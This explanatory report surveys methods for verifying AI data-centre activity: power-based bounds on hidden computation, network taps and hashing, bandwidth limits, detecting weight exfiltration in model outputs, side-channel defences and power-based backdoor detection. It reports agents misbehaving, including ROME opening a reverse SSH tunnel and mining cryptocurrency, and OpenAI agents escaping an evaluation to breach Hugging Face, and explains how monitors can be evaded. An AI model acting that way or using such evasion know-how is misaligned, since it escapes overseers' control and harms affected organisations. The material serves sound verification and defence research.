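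Most of the assumptions favour the person hiding work. The formula combines the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work, but there may be no real schedule that achieves all three at once. It also uses NVIDIA's published peak speeds. The maximum falls to 0.91 with the speeds that the researchers' own programs reached.

The voltage is an exception. The chip's clock, which determines the voltage, stayed within about 3% while declared work was measured, but a real operator could change it deliberately. That would widen the range of energy use for declared work and might let hidden operations use less energy, so 1.16 could be too low for an operator with full control. The measurements come from one GPU model and its own energy counter. A separate meter on the power cable would also record the power used by cooling and lost in conversion, which would make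 the overhead more uncertain.

### A schedule that passed the energy test

Kimpson and colleagues tested how much of this room an operator could use in practice by comparing pairs of runs on another A100. Both runs in a pair did the same declared work in the same ten seconds, but one also did hidden work. A run passed if it used no more energy than three standard deviations above the average for honest runs.

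When declared work used 10% of capacity, hidden work using 19% of capacity passed without triggering the alarm. When declared work used 15%, the figure was 29%, and at 21.6% it was 41%. The formula allows up to 72% at 21.6% declared use, so the true limit is between 41% and 72%. In the 41% case, the highest-energy run was only 0.86% below the alarm threshold.

The 0.41 result shows that computation can be hidden from a power reading, but it counts operations, not progress in training a model. The hidden operations used about 0.54 picojoules each, close to the researchers' figure for multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. Real training would probably use more energy per operation, so fewer operations should go undetected.

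### What further checks contribute

Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how much the bound falls as an inspector gains more information or assumes more about the hidden work. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Added condition | What changes | Largest amount of hidden work |
|---|---|---|
| Declared number format checked | Starting point | 1.16 |
| Declared work re-run at a known clock speed | Uncertainty about its cost falls from 1.09 to about 0.05 picojoules per operation | 0.34 |
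| Hidden work assumed to resemble a language model | Its lowest cost rises from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules per operation | 0.071 |
| Chip assumed not to have been cold | Uncertainty about overhead falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work on the inspector's own chips shows how much energy it should have used. The remaining uncertainty comes from differences between the inspector's chips and the operator's. Energy use on three other A100s agreed to within 2–3%, but differences between GPU models could be larger. If the uncertainty were 0.2 picojoules instead of 0.05, the bound on hidden computation would be 0.54.

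For this step, the inspector must also know the clock speed, because otherwise the operator could run the same work at a different voltage. Without the clock speed, re-running the work leaves the bound at about 1, hardly better than checking the number format alone. The chip could report its clock speed with a cryptographic proof, the data centre could lock the clock, or an antenna might detect the speed from outside. Kimpson and colleagues say none of these methods is ready for use.

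The assumption about language models lowers the bound the most, by almost fivefold. Kimpson and colleagues ran one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, in 8-bit form on real text. The more efficient of two versions used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. But no one can confirm from a power meter that hidden work is of this kind, and the researchers don't claim that all useful computation uses as much energy. An operator who found a way to do useful work with less energy could hide more of it.

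A weaker assumption is that hidden training uses 16-bit numbers, because 8-bit integers are impractical for training a leading model from scratch. This lowers the starting point from 1.16 to 0.66, and the figure with re-running at a known clock speed from 0.34 to 0.23.

The last condition rules out a cold chip, because a chip that is busy throughout the period can't have the low overhead of one that has just been switched on. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of the remaining 0.059. If the inspector had a trusted measurement of the overhead, the bound would fall to about 0.03.

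As a rough illustration, suppose the single-chip figures applied to each of 10,000 A100s. At the figure of 1.16, the hidden work could reach 10^26 operations in about 320 days, and at 0.059 it would take about 17 years. But Kimpson and colleagues give no formula for a whole data centre, because an operator could choose how to divide the declared work among chips.

The researchers also use only the total energy over each period. If the energy used by computation and overhead could change freely from moment to moment, an inspector would learn nothing more from a detailed power recording than from that total. Real chips can't vary it so freely, so the recording might reveal more, but the researchers leave this to future work.

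The bound applies to an operator who controls the whole machine. A laboratory monitoring its own AI agents could meet some of the conditions that are difficult for a treaty inspector by locking the chips' clock speeds and re-running work on identical chips. Nobody has tested the method on agents.

### Estimating training computation from GPU readings

Other work tries to estimate how many operations a training run used, usually without assuming that anyone is hiding anything. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe two methods that need no power readings. The first counts operations from the model's design and the amount of training data, with a factor of three to include the backward pass. The second uses the chips:

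operations = training time × number of chips × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. For example, a thousand A100s training for 30 days at 40% utilisation would do about 3.2 × 10^23 operations. The accuracy of this figure depends on the utilisation estimate, and utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

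Power readings can replace some of this guesswork. One experiment measured language model training on two linked V100s, an older NVIDIA chip, in 88 configurations with known operation counts. A simple formula fitted to two-thirds of the configurations predicted the counts for the rest with a median error of 12.9% using power alone. Adding memory activity and traffic between the chips raised the error to 15.1%, but a small neural network given all three inputs reduced it to 10.4%.

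These errors are much smaller than the uncertainty in Kimpson and colleagues' bound because energy per operation varied relatively little across the V100 jobs, which all trained similar models in one 16-bit format and kept both chips busy. Deliberate attempts to mislead the estimator raised its median error to about 25%, and in the worst case it missed 41% of the operations. The neural network was the most accurate version of the estimator on ordinary jobs but the easiest to mislead. One person designed both the estimator and the attempts to mislead it, so a more determined opponent might do better.

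*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests another method, which avoids converting power into operations. The inspector counts the hours that chips are active, then works out how many of those hours the declared work would have needed on an efficiently run machine. Suppose 100 A100s are active for a day and the operator declares 1.08 × 10^21 operations. If the inspector assumes that the chips can reach 50% utilisation, the declared work accounts for 80 of the 100 chip-days, and 20 are unexplained.

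Those 20 chip-days might contain hidden work, but an honest operator whose chips reached only 40% utilisation would produce the same result. Assuming a lower utilisation would avoid the false alarm, but it would also let a more efficient operator hide work in the hours saved. The report suggests basing the assumption on what similar machines achieve in practice and helping honest operators reach that level.

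The same report also considers estimating the number of operations from power. A further difficulty here is that chips often recalculate intermediate results during training instead of storing them. This uses energy but doesn't count towards the computation that the model's design requires, so an operator could describe hidden work as recalculation. The report proposes limiting how much recalculation operators may do. Banning it would simplify the accounting but make training considerably less efficient.

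## Traffic entering and leaving the machines

Even if an operator hides computation from a power meter, the finished model or its answers must travel over a cable to reach anyone outside the building, so an inspector can monitor the cables too. This traffic can show what the chips worked on as well as how hard they worked. AI companies have their own reason to be interested, since the same monitoring could catch someone stealing a model's weights.

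### Inside and outside the building

Engineers call traffic between a data centre and the outside world north-south traffic, and traffic among the machines inside it east-west traffic. An observer can see how much data is moving, when, and usually where to, even if the traffic is encrypted. Chips that serve a chatbot send out a small, steady stream of text, whereas chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data in every iteration. A very large upload to an unfamiliar address could be a stolen model or a backup.

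A monitor could learn much more from the contents of the traffic. Companies often decrypt customers' messages before they reach the AI chips, so a monitor placed after that point could read them. Where traffic is still encrypted, the operator usually holds the keys and could hand them over later.

| Traffic | What it carries | What the contents reveal | Estimated cost of tapping, as a share of the data centre's cost |
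|---|---|---|---|
| Between the data centre and the outside world | Prompts, answers, commands from staff | What people use the model for | Less than 0.01% |
| Between chips and storage | Training data, weights, saved copies of models | Which models are running and what data they train on | 0.3–0.5% |
| Between chips | Intermediate results, weight updates | Which calculations the chips are doing | 0.2–1.5% |

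The cost estimates come from *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by Naci Cankaya, last updated in April 2026. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, and wrote or co-wrote most of the detailed proposals for tapping AI data centres, so the estimates in those proposals are not independent of one another.

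North-south traffic is cheap to tap because there is little of it. Cankaya calculates that 256 NVIDIA GPUs serving a chatbot would produce about 385,000 tokens a second. Each token may be sent in its own message of about 250 bytes, nearly all of it formatting, which comes to 96 megabytes a second, or 0.77 gigabits. An inexpensive network card can handle 10 gigabits a second. By the same calculation, a data centre with 200,000 GPUs would send out about 600 gigabits a second.

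East-west traffic, which runs between chips, is much heavier, and Cankaya expects that inspectors could only sample it. Data sent over longer distances travels as light through glass fibre and is fairly easy to copy. Within a rack, data often travels through copper, which is harder to tap. A copper tap has to read the electrical signal and send it on again, which adds delay and requires help from the equipment's manufacturer. Google links more than 9,000 of its own AI chips into a single group, so an entire training run for a leading model could finish inside one group without crossing a tap placed between groups.

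### Limiting how much can get through

The simplest method is to limit the speed of some of the cables. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection would carry enough data for the group to answer questions in text, but too little for it to join a large training run efficiently. This limit would work without anyone reading the traffic or the operator's code.

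Consider a model with a trillion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. When several groups of chips train such a model together, each group has to share an update for every weight. If the updates are as large as the weights, sending one full set over a 100-gigabit link takes

16 trillion bits ÷ 100 billion bits per second = 160 seconds.

If each iteration would otherwise take one second, waiting for this transfer every time would make training about 160 times slower, or 17 times slower with ten-second iterations. Inference needs to send far less data. At Cankaya's rate, 128 chips would send out about 0.4 gigabits a second, so an inspector could set the limit at 1 gigabit a second. Sending one set of updates would then take nearly four and a half hours.

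A limit also slows theft. Copying the 2 terabytes of weights through a channel that carries 1 megabyte a second would take about 23 days, which would give the company's security staff time to notice.

Both examples assume that the sender transmits every number at full size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that thieves could compress a model much further than the companies that run it do, because a thief can use computing time to repair the model afterwards, while a company needs it to work immediately. The researchers compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to about a sixteenth of its size, and after repair its accuracy on a general-knowledge test was only 1.6% lower. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training.

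At that ratio, the 23 days shrink to about 35 hours. Brown and colleagues suggest that ratios of 100 or more may be possible for larger models, which would cut the time to less than six hours. But they base this on how closely the compressed weights of a larger model matched the originals, not on a test of whether the repaired model worked.

Training can also work while transferring less data, for instance if the groups exchange updates less often. If they exchanged updates once every 500 one-second iterations, a 160-second transfer would lengthen training by about a third, although the model might also learn less from each iteration. Scher and Thiergart consider training spread over many sites a serious problem for verification, because several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together complete a run that no single group could. A limit on traffic therefore has to be far tighter than the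 simple calculation suggests, and inspectors would have to revise it as training methods improve.

Limits on outgoing traffic can't be tightened indefinitely, because customers still need their answers. The 256 GPUs in Cankaya's example legitimately send 96 megabytes a second, so a thief who hid stolen data in about 1% of that traffic could send out about 1 megabyte a second. Preventing this requires some way to check that the answers are what they appear to be.

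### Fingerprinting the traffic and re-running the model

A tap copies the data passing through a cable. On glass fibre, the tap can be a simple splitter, made by fusing two fibres so that part of the light crosses into the second one. Keeping a copy of everything would give inspectors the operator's business secrets and its customers' conversations, so the proposals have the tap send out only hashes, which act as fingerprints of the data.

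A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the common function SHA-256. Changing one letter of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same hash. Once an operator's traffic has been hashed, an inspector can therefore ask for the data later and use the hash to check that it hasn't been changed.

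Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway that does this for everything entering or leaving a data centre. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft, describes how inspectors could use the hashes:

1. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets and sends the hashes to the verifier. A splitter on this line gives the operator a copy, so the operator can check that nothing else is leaving.
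2. The operator stores the original data and keeps a record of which hashes belong to which requests.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data to a set of isolated computers inside the data centre.
4. Those computers hash the data again to check that it is the original. They then run the declared model on the recorded prompts and compare the results with the recorded answers.
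5. The verifier receives a verdict but never sees the data.

The operator fails the check if data are missing or a hash is wrong. If the data are genuine but the re-run gives a different answer, either the declaration was false or something malfunctioned, and the two sides need to investigate.

The verifier needs surprisingly few checks. If a share p of the operator's records is false, the chance that n random checks include at least one false record is

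1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 0.1% of records are false, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. However, the formula assumes that checking a false record always reveals that it is false.

Hashing alone doesn't protect the operator's secrets if the verifier can guess the data. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of around 200,000. If the tap hashed every token separately in a predictable wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities in advance and match each hash to its token. Cankaya and colleagues recommend hashing at least ten tokens together, which leaves too many combinations to try.

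The gateway also has to stop the operator from hiding messages in the timing or addressing of packets. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, and it overwrites parts of the addressing information that senders can normally choose. The replacement values come from random numbers that both sides help generate, so neither side can use them to send a message.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing a year of hashes from a data centre with 100,000 GPUs running at full speed would take 200 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes), and storing the original data would take 1,260 petabytes. They assume a separate hash and a full wrapper for every token, so better data handling could cut the storage needed by several orders of magnitude. Disks for the original data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The taps would cost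 even less. Cankaya's research note estimates that the materials for 200,000 GPUs would cost $885,000, even if traffic is 100 times heavier than expected.

Nobody has yet built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of it in software that handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. They expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device. Other industries already use fast taps. The German stock exchange records its trading traffic with 60 of them, and some traders have an incentive to hide what they are doing.

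Network taps at the edge of the building can make it harder for an operator to send out the results of undeclared work, but they cannot stop the operator from running that work inside. Checking the answers may still help indirectly, because the time the chips spent on confirmed work was not available for anything else.

### Why a re-run may give a different answer

Two runs of the same model on the same prompt can produce different text because of rounding, even if no one has tampered with either run. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds up to 1,010.

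A GPU splits its sums into pieces and adds the pieces in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests it is processing together. A different order can round the result slightly differently. A language model chooses each token by comparing scores, so when two scores are almost equal, a rounding difference can change which token it chooses and, with it, the rest of the answer. The hashes then no longer match.

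A verifier can respond by reproducing the original rounding exactly. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated runs agreed to the last bit when they matched in GPU model, software, number format, the way the model was divided among GPUs, and the number of requests processed together. Of these, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, so an operator would have to log one extra whole number for each batch. The exceptions were a few programs for compressed weights, which add numbers in whatever order they arrive, so their results never repeat exactly.

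The verifier may not need the same type of GPU. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU, and used it to predict their results bit for bit. The program is a slow proof of concept. Most of the tests covered separate parts of one AI model with 4 billion weights, though Cankaya also checked a complete pass through it.

If exact re-runs work on a commercial service, rounding differences can help expose an operator who misreports the chip or the software, because a re-run on the reported setup will usually produce different digits. A matching result doesn't always prove that the operator reported the batch size correctly. Some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, gave identical results, and for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens the batch size often made no difference to prefill.

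### Catching stolen weights in ordinary answers

Other researchers accept that re-runs will differ slightly and ask how much data an attacker could hide in the differences. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has taken over a company's inference server and sends out the weights by altering the model's answers. Unlike in a treaty inspection, the company and the verifier are on the same side.

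A language model normally picks tokens with some randomness, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The company logs the seed, so the verifier can regenerate the same numbers and work out which token the server should have chosen. If the recorded token is different, the verifier estimates the probability that rounding caused the difference, and flags the token if that probability is too low.

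The verifier gives the model the prompt and the recorded answer together and checks every position in a single pass, as in prefill, rather than generating the answer again. A changed token therefore doesn't disrupt the rest of the comparison. Checking also takes less GPU time than generating, since GPUs typically run three to five times more efficiently in prefill than in decode.

Rinberg and colleagues counted how many different tokens the verifier would accept at each position, rather than guessing what a thief might do. A thief can send nothing at a position where the verifier would accept only one token, and at most one bit where it would accept two. Only about 2% of positions left any real choice, so a thief can send little information this way.

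In tests on 500 prompts, the best result came from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights. The check cut the information a thief could send unnoticed to less than 0.5% of what the text could otherwise carry, which would make theft more than 200 times slower. By the researchers' estimate, a 1-terabyte model that could have left in about a day would take more than 200 days. (They give the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.)

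Cankaya and colleagues draw a much more worrying conclusion from the same result, which they convert to about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second would leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a 1-terabyte model in less than three days. The two estimates differ because Rinberg and colleagues assumed far less traffic. Cankaya and colleagues' estimate is a worst case in which every GPU is busy and the thief controls every answer, but it shows why they consider hidden data in model outputs the biggest remaining leak through their gateway. Exact re-runs could close most of that leak.

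Rinberg and colleagues also left open how to combine the evidence from many tokens. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one mismatch in 41–87% of honest responses, depending on the model, so acting on any single mismatch would be unworkable. They therefore give more weight to mismatches at positions where one token scored clearly above the others, because rounding is less likely to explain those.

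Their detector keeps a running total, much like the one proposed for a building's power meter. Imagine that 10% of honest responses contain a mismatch of a certain kind. At the detector's most aggressive setting, a response with such a mismatch multiplies the total by 5.5, and one without it halves the total. For honest traffic, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1,

so the total has no tendency to grow. If mismatches become more common, it does. The detector combines seven such totals, each for a different kind of mismatch, and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200. This limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, however long the monitoring lasts, as long as the prompts and the software stay like those used to set it up.

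The researchers tested the detector on four models, using 1,000 simulated streams of 250 responses per model. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the detector caught every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 responses, and raised no false alarms. When the attacker did know it, the results depended heavily on the model. On Qwen3-32B, the detector caught every stream that leaked about 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 responses. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none, even at 0.030 bits per token, because honest runs of that model produce more of the suspicious mismatches.

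At 0.030 bits per token, the data centre with 200,000 GPUs would still leak a 2-terabyte model in about 15 days. But a service of that size answers far more than 250 requests per second, so a longer test might have caught the leak. Keeping the seed from the attacker also seems well worth the effort.

None of this would catch a model that leaks information through its choice of words. A re-run would produce the same words and confirm that the answer was genuine, and Rinberg and colleagues say their method doesn't cover this case. A model limited to text can't read its own weights, so it would have difficulty leaking them, but it could leak secrets from its context. An agent that had gained control of the inference server would be in the same position as the human attacker in these experiments, though no one has tested the methods on such an agent. A bandwidth limit works the same way whether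 a person or an AI is sending the data.

### Closing the other ways out

A tap misses any data that leaves by another route. Someone could carry a disk out of the building, or equipment hidden in a server could communicate without using the monitored cables. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) examines how to close such routes in an existing data centre whose owner may be trying to cheat.

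The report doesn't try to stop every bit. It aims to hold leaks to a few kilobits a second, which is much cheaper. It relies on a standard formula for the most information that a channel can carry:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N).

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the range of frequencies available, S is the strength of the signal and N is the strength of the noise. A defender can reduce C by weakening the signal or adding noise. Limiting a channel with a frequency range of 1 gigahertz to 1 kilobit a second requires noise about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal.

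The report describes an example for a group of eight racks:

| Possible route | Defence |
|---|---|
| Radio waves | A sheet-metal enclosure, with a jammer and a listening antenna inside |
| Power cables | Filters that block high frequencies, plus added noise at the frequencies that filters let through |
| Sound and vibration | Gaps and metal sheets between racks, with vibration-absorbing mounts underneath |
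| Cooling water | Electrical grounding, and a transparent tank in which the water falls through air |
| Unmonitored light in the fibre | Equipment at the boundary that converts the light to an electrical signal and back |
| Holes drilled from below | A tempered glass plate under each rack, which shatters if anyone drills into it |

The jammer would normally drown out the signals the antenna is meant to detect. But the verifier controls both, so it can briefly switch the jammer off at unpredictable moments or subtract the noise, which it knows exactly. Guards, cameras and surprise inspections protect the equipment from tampering. Inspectors could also X-ray some servers or take them apart, though destroying ten racks would cost tens of millions of dollars.

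MIRI estimates that the materials would cost $35,000–150,000 for each group of eight racks, or about 0.1–0.5% of the price of the racks. The estimate excludes guards and inspections, and the cost of the power filters could change it considerably, because manufacturers now make most of them by hand. The report is based on three weeks of research, and nobody has built the system or tried to break it.

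At 5 kilobits a second, copying a model with 70 billion weights at one byte each would take more than three years. Compressed to about one bit per weight, as in Brown and colleagues' experiment, the same model would take a little over five months. For a trillion weights, the compressed copy would take about six years, by which time the model would probably be worth little.

The limit gives much weaker protection against someone who wants only a model's answers. Five kilobits is about 600 characters of text, so an operator could run a forbidden model inside the building and read its output in real time. Cankaya and colleagues recognise this combination of hidden computation and a very small leak as the main remaining risk, and say inspectors would also need to check how the chips are being used.

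MIRI designed these defences against a state that owns the building and can hide equipment there. An AI agent can't install equipment, so a laboratory worried about its own agents would probably gain more from controlling the ordinary network connections.

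## What the signals reveal about a model's conduct

In the experiments described so far, people hide training or steal weights. A laboratory that runs AI agents also has to consider that a model may misbehave even when the staff are honest. A power meter or network monitor might detect misbehaviour that changes the load on a machine or sends data somewhere unusual, but probably not misbehaviour that consists only of words.

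| Conduct | Possible trace | Innocent cause of the same trace |
|---|---|---|
| Starting an unauthorised job on a GPU | Change in current and chip counters | A permitted job that is missing from the reference |
| Mining cryptocurrency | Long, heavy load and traffic to a mining service | Scientific computing, for the load |
| Copying weights to the outside | Very large upload | A backup |
| Contacting an unknown server | Connection to a new address | A software update |
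| Lying | None known, apart from the length of the answer | A true answer of the same length |

Most of the detectors in earlier sections identify the type of work a machine is doing. To recognise a lie, a monitor would also have to know the content of the answer and what the model had reason to believe.

### An agent exposed by a firewall

*Let It Flow* (2025) contains the clearest published case of infrastructure signals exposing an agent's conduct. It describes how a research team affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, trained ROME, an agent that writes and runs software. ROME attempted training tasks inside sandboxes, where it could run commands, and a program rewarded it for succeeding.

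Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. When they compared the alert times with their training logs, they found that the unusual traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code. The logs also contained the commands that had caused the traffic.

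In one episode, ROME opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. SSH is a standard way to control a computer remotely. Firewalls usually stop outsiders from connecting to a protected machine, but a reverse tunnel starts from the inside and lets an outsider connect through it. ROME also used some of the team's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of its instructions or needed for its tasks.

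The firewall alerts showed that something was wrong, but the researchers needed the command logs to tell a misbehaving agent from a hacker. The case also rests on the developers' own account, which gives neither a date nor the amount ROME mined. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes the mining as an attempt, whereas the team says the mining diverted computing power from training.

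The alerts came from network traffic, and the team reports no power measurements. But mining can be visible in a GPU's physical signals. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) describes two earlier studies of miners that people had installed. Pott and colleagues detected 99.86% of them from readings such as temperature, fan speed and power. Xiao and colleagues measured currents of up to 30 amps during mining, which produced a magnetic field of about 100 microteslas near the GPU, roughly twice as strong as the Earth's.

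Mining might have been harder to notice on ROME's servers. The team's training software switches GPUs between running the agent and updating its weights, so their load varies a lot even when nothing is wrong. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would not flag mining, since it detects only training, and Kimpson's signature check would need a reference recording that covered all the normal variation.

### Alerts that staff misread or never received

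In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes three alerts:

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program checks which network services respond | Staff traced it to the evaluation and let the run continue |
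| 5 July | An internal server had failed after heavy use by the agents | Staff found unauthorised administrator access and took the server offline, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual requests to an identity service | Staff investigated, and linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in the next day |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, after the first two alerts. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. The alert on 19 July came from separate activity aimed at OpenAI's systems. Staff connected this activity to the break-in only when they found that the agents held some of the credentials Hugging Face had replaced after the attack.

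A current probe on the GPUs might never have shown anything unusual. The models were running inference, as OpenAI intended, and the break-in took place on other machines. The same is probably true of many agents, since the GPU produces the commands but an ordinary server carries them out.

OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its present system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Such monitoring depends on models continuing to write down their plans, which the UK AI Security Institute expects them to do less reliably in future. OpenAI is also adding sensors to its machines and alerts for unusual volumes of outgoing data.

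Other incidents were discovered without any such alert. SentiSense's *OpenAI Uncovers Rogue AI Agents Hacking Outside Its Network* reports that Anthropic found its models had breached three organisations' systems only when it reviewed 141,006 test sessions, and that two of the three hadn't noticed. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, both companies largely blamed tasks that were too difficult or impossible and operational mistakes that gave agents internet access.

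Fortune (2026) reported that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, had found traces on several websites of agents that OpenAI had apparently built. The agents had posted messages and shared data with one another. In October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose two incidents it rated "critical".

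These cases can't establish how often infrastructure signals catch a misbehaving agent, because nobody can count the missed incidents. They do show that an alert is of little use if the people who receive it decide the activity is part of a test.

### Changes to a model's weights

Some tampering does alter the computation on the chip itself. Paul and Zuzak (2025), in *Michscan*, tested whether power measurements can reveal that someone has changed a model's weights. They used a microcontroller, a small processor of the kind found in sensors and wearable devices, and four very small models that recognise spoken keywords or classify images. The method has five steps:

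1. Before anyone can have tampered with the model, run it 500 times on one fixed input and record the power each time.
2. Filter the recordings to keep only frequencies close to 225 kHz, where this chip's computation was clearest.
3. Choose one recording at random as a template and calculate how closely each of the other 499 matches it.
4. Later, run the same input five times and compare those recordings with the template in the same way.
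5. Raise an alarm if the five new scores are too different from the 499 old ones.

The last step uses the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all 504 scores and checks whether the new ones cluster at one end. If nothing has changed, every order is equally likely, and the chance that the five new scores are the five lowest is about 1 in 266 billion. Paul and Zuzak set the alarm to go off when the probability of a result fell below 1 in 100,000.

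The tests covered 100 altered versions of each model for each kind of tampering, along with 100 checks of the original. The table gives the range across the four models.

| Test | Flagged using three recordings | Flagged using five recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model retrained to respond to a hidden trigger | 59–84% | 100% |
| Final layer retrained on wrong labels | 43–77% | 100% |
| Four weights changed in the final layer | 9–27% | 100% |
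| Unmodified model | 26–77% | 0% |

In another test on one of the models, the method detected all 300 alterations to an early layer, including changes to a single bit.

The false alarms with three recordings give reason to doubt the stated probabilities. If the test's assumptions held, a threshold of 1 in 100,000 would keep false alarms about that rare regardless of the number of recordings. The 400 checks of unmodified models with five recordings are a better guide to the false alarm rate. They produced no false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%. At that rate, a device that checked itself every minute would raise about 11 false alarms a day.

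Michscan also needs a new template for every device and after every legitimate update. Paul and Zuzak acknowledge that it can't tell tampering from a failing component or a change in the surroundings. They designed it for customers who aren't allowed to see a model's weights. A laboratory worried about changes to its own model could compare a hash of the weights with an earlier one, which would be much simpler.

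### Manipulated inputs

Paul and Zuzak also ran the experiment closest to a test for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) looked for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Such inputs tend to produce unusual patterns of activity inside the model, and these can affect the chip's power draw.

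The raw recordings were so noisy that one of an ordinary image and one of a manipulated image looked almost the same. The difference became visible only when Paul and Zuzak averaged 150 recordings of each kind, which reduces random noise by a factor of about 12. But an attacker may submit an input only once, so the researchers developed a statistical test that compares a single recording with a baseline from ordinary inputs. On three small models and two microcontrollers, it missed 40 manipulated inputs and raised no false alarms in 318,400 tests.

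A chatbot would be much harder to monitor this way than an image classifier, which receives inputs of a fixed size and does the same sequence of operations on each. A chatbot's prompts vary greatly in length and subject, so there is no simple baseline for a normal prompt, and a jailbreak can consist of ordinary sentences.

Work on larger hardware has mostly tried to recognise what a machine is running. *Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights* (2024) measured power at a computer's display and USB connections, which was enough to identify the family of neural network on the GPU or the video clip it was rendering. The paper suggests using the same measurements to detect malicious activity. *ShadowScope* (2025) combines several side-channel signals to check GPU computation, and *What's Your NIC Whispering?* (2026) uses electromagnetic leakage from a network card to recognise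 network threats.

### Recovering text from a model's experts

Physical signals might also reveal some of the text a model is processing. Many large language models contain sub-networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers with 32 experts each, and uses four per layer for each token. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) investigates how much of the text someone could reconstruct from the router's choices alone.

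There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts out of 32, so one layer's choice carries at most log₂(35,960) ≈ 15.1 bits, and 24 layers carry at most 363 bits. Some choices are much more common than others, which lowers the limit to 206 bits per token. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes only log₂(201,088) ≈ 17.6 bits, so the choices could identify the token even if most of the information in them were redundant.

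Nuriyev and Kulp ran 100 million tokens of web text through the model, recorded which experts it used, and trained a second model to reconstruct the text from those records. The second model recovered 91.2% of the tokens in new 32-token passages. A simpler version that processed each token separately recovered 63.1%, so the surrounding tokens accounted for much of the accuracy.

These figures assume that the attacker knows exactly which experts the model used in all 24 layers. Nuriyev and Kulp took these choices from the model's software and did not measure them physically. When they replaced some of the choices with random ones to imitate measurement errors, the reconstruction became less accurate but was still possible. They did not test whether a decoder trained on one model works on another. In 2025, Ding and colleagues had inferred the active experts from a GPU's performance counters,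 so software on the machine can obtain at least some of this information.

*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt to infer each token a model chooses from the electromagnetic emissions of a small device, measured with a probe beside it. The attack focuses on the last large multiplication for each token, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score.

A shared data centre is a much less favourable place to measure. When gpt-oss-20b processes one token, four of the 32 experts in a layer are active. If a server processes tokens from 64 users together, and the choices are independent and evenly spread, the chance that a particular expert stays idle is

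(28/32)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.0002.

Nearly every expert is then active in every layer. A sensor might still detect that some experts are busier than others, but an observer would have to work out which user's token went to which expert. The sensor would also pick up signals from other chips nearby.

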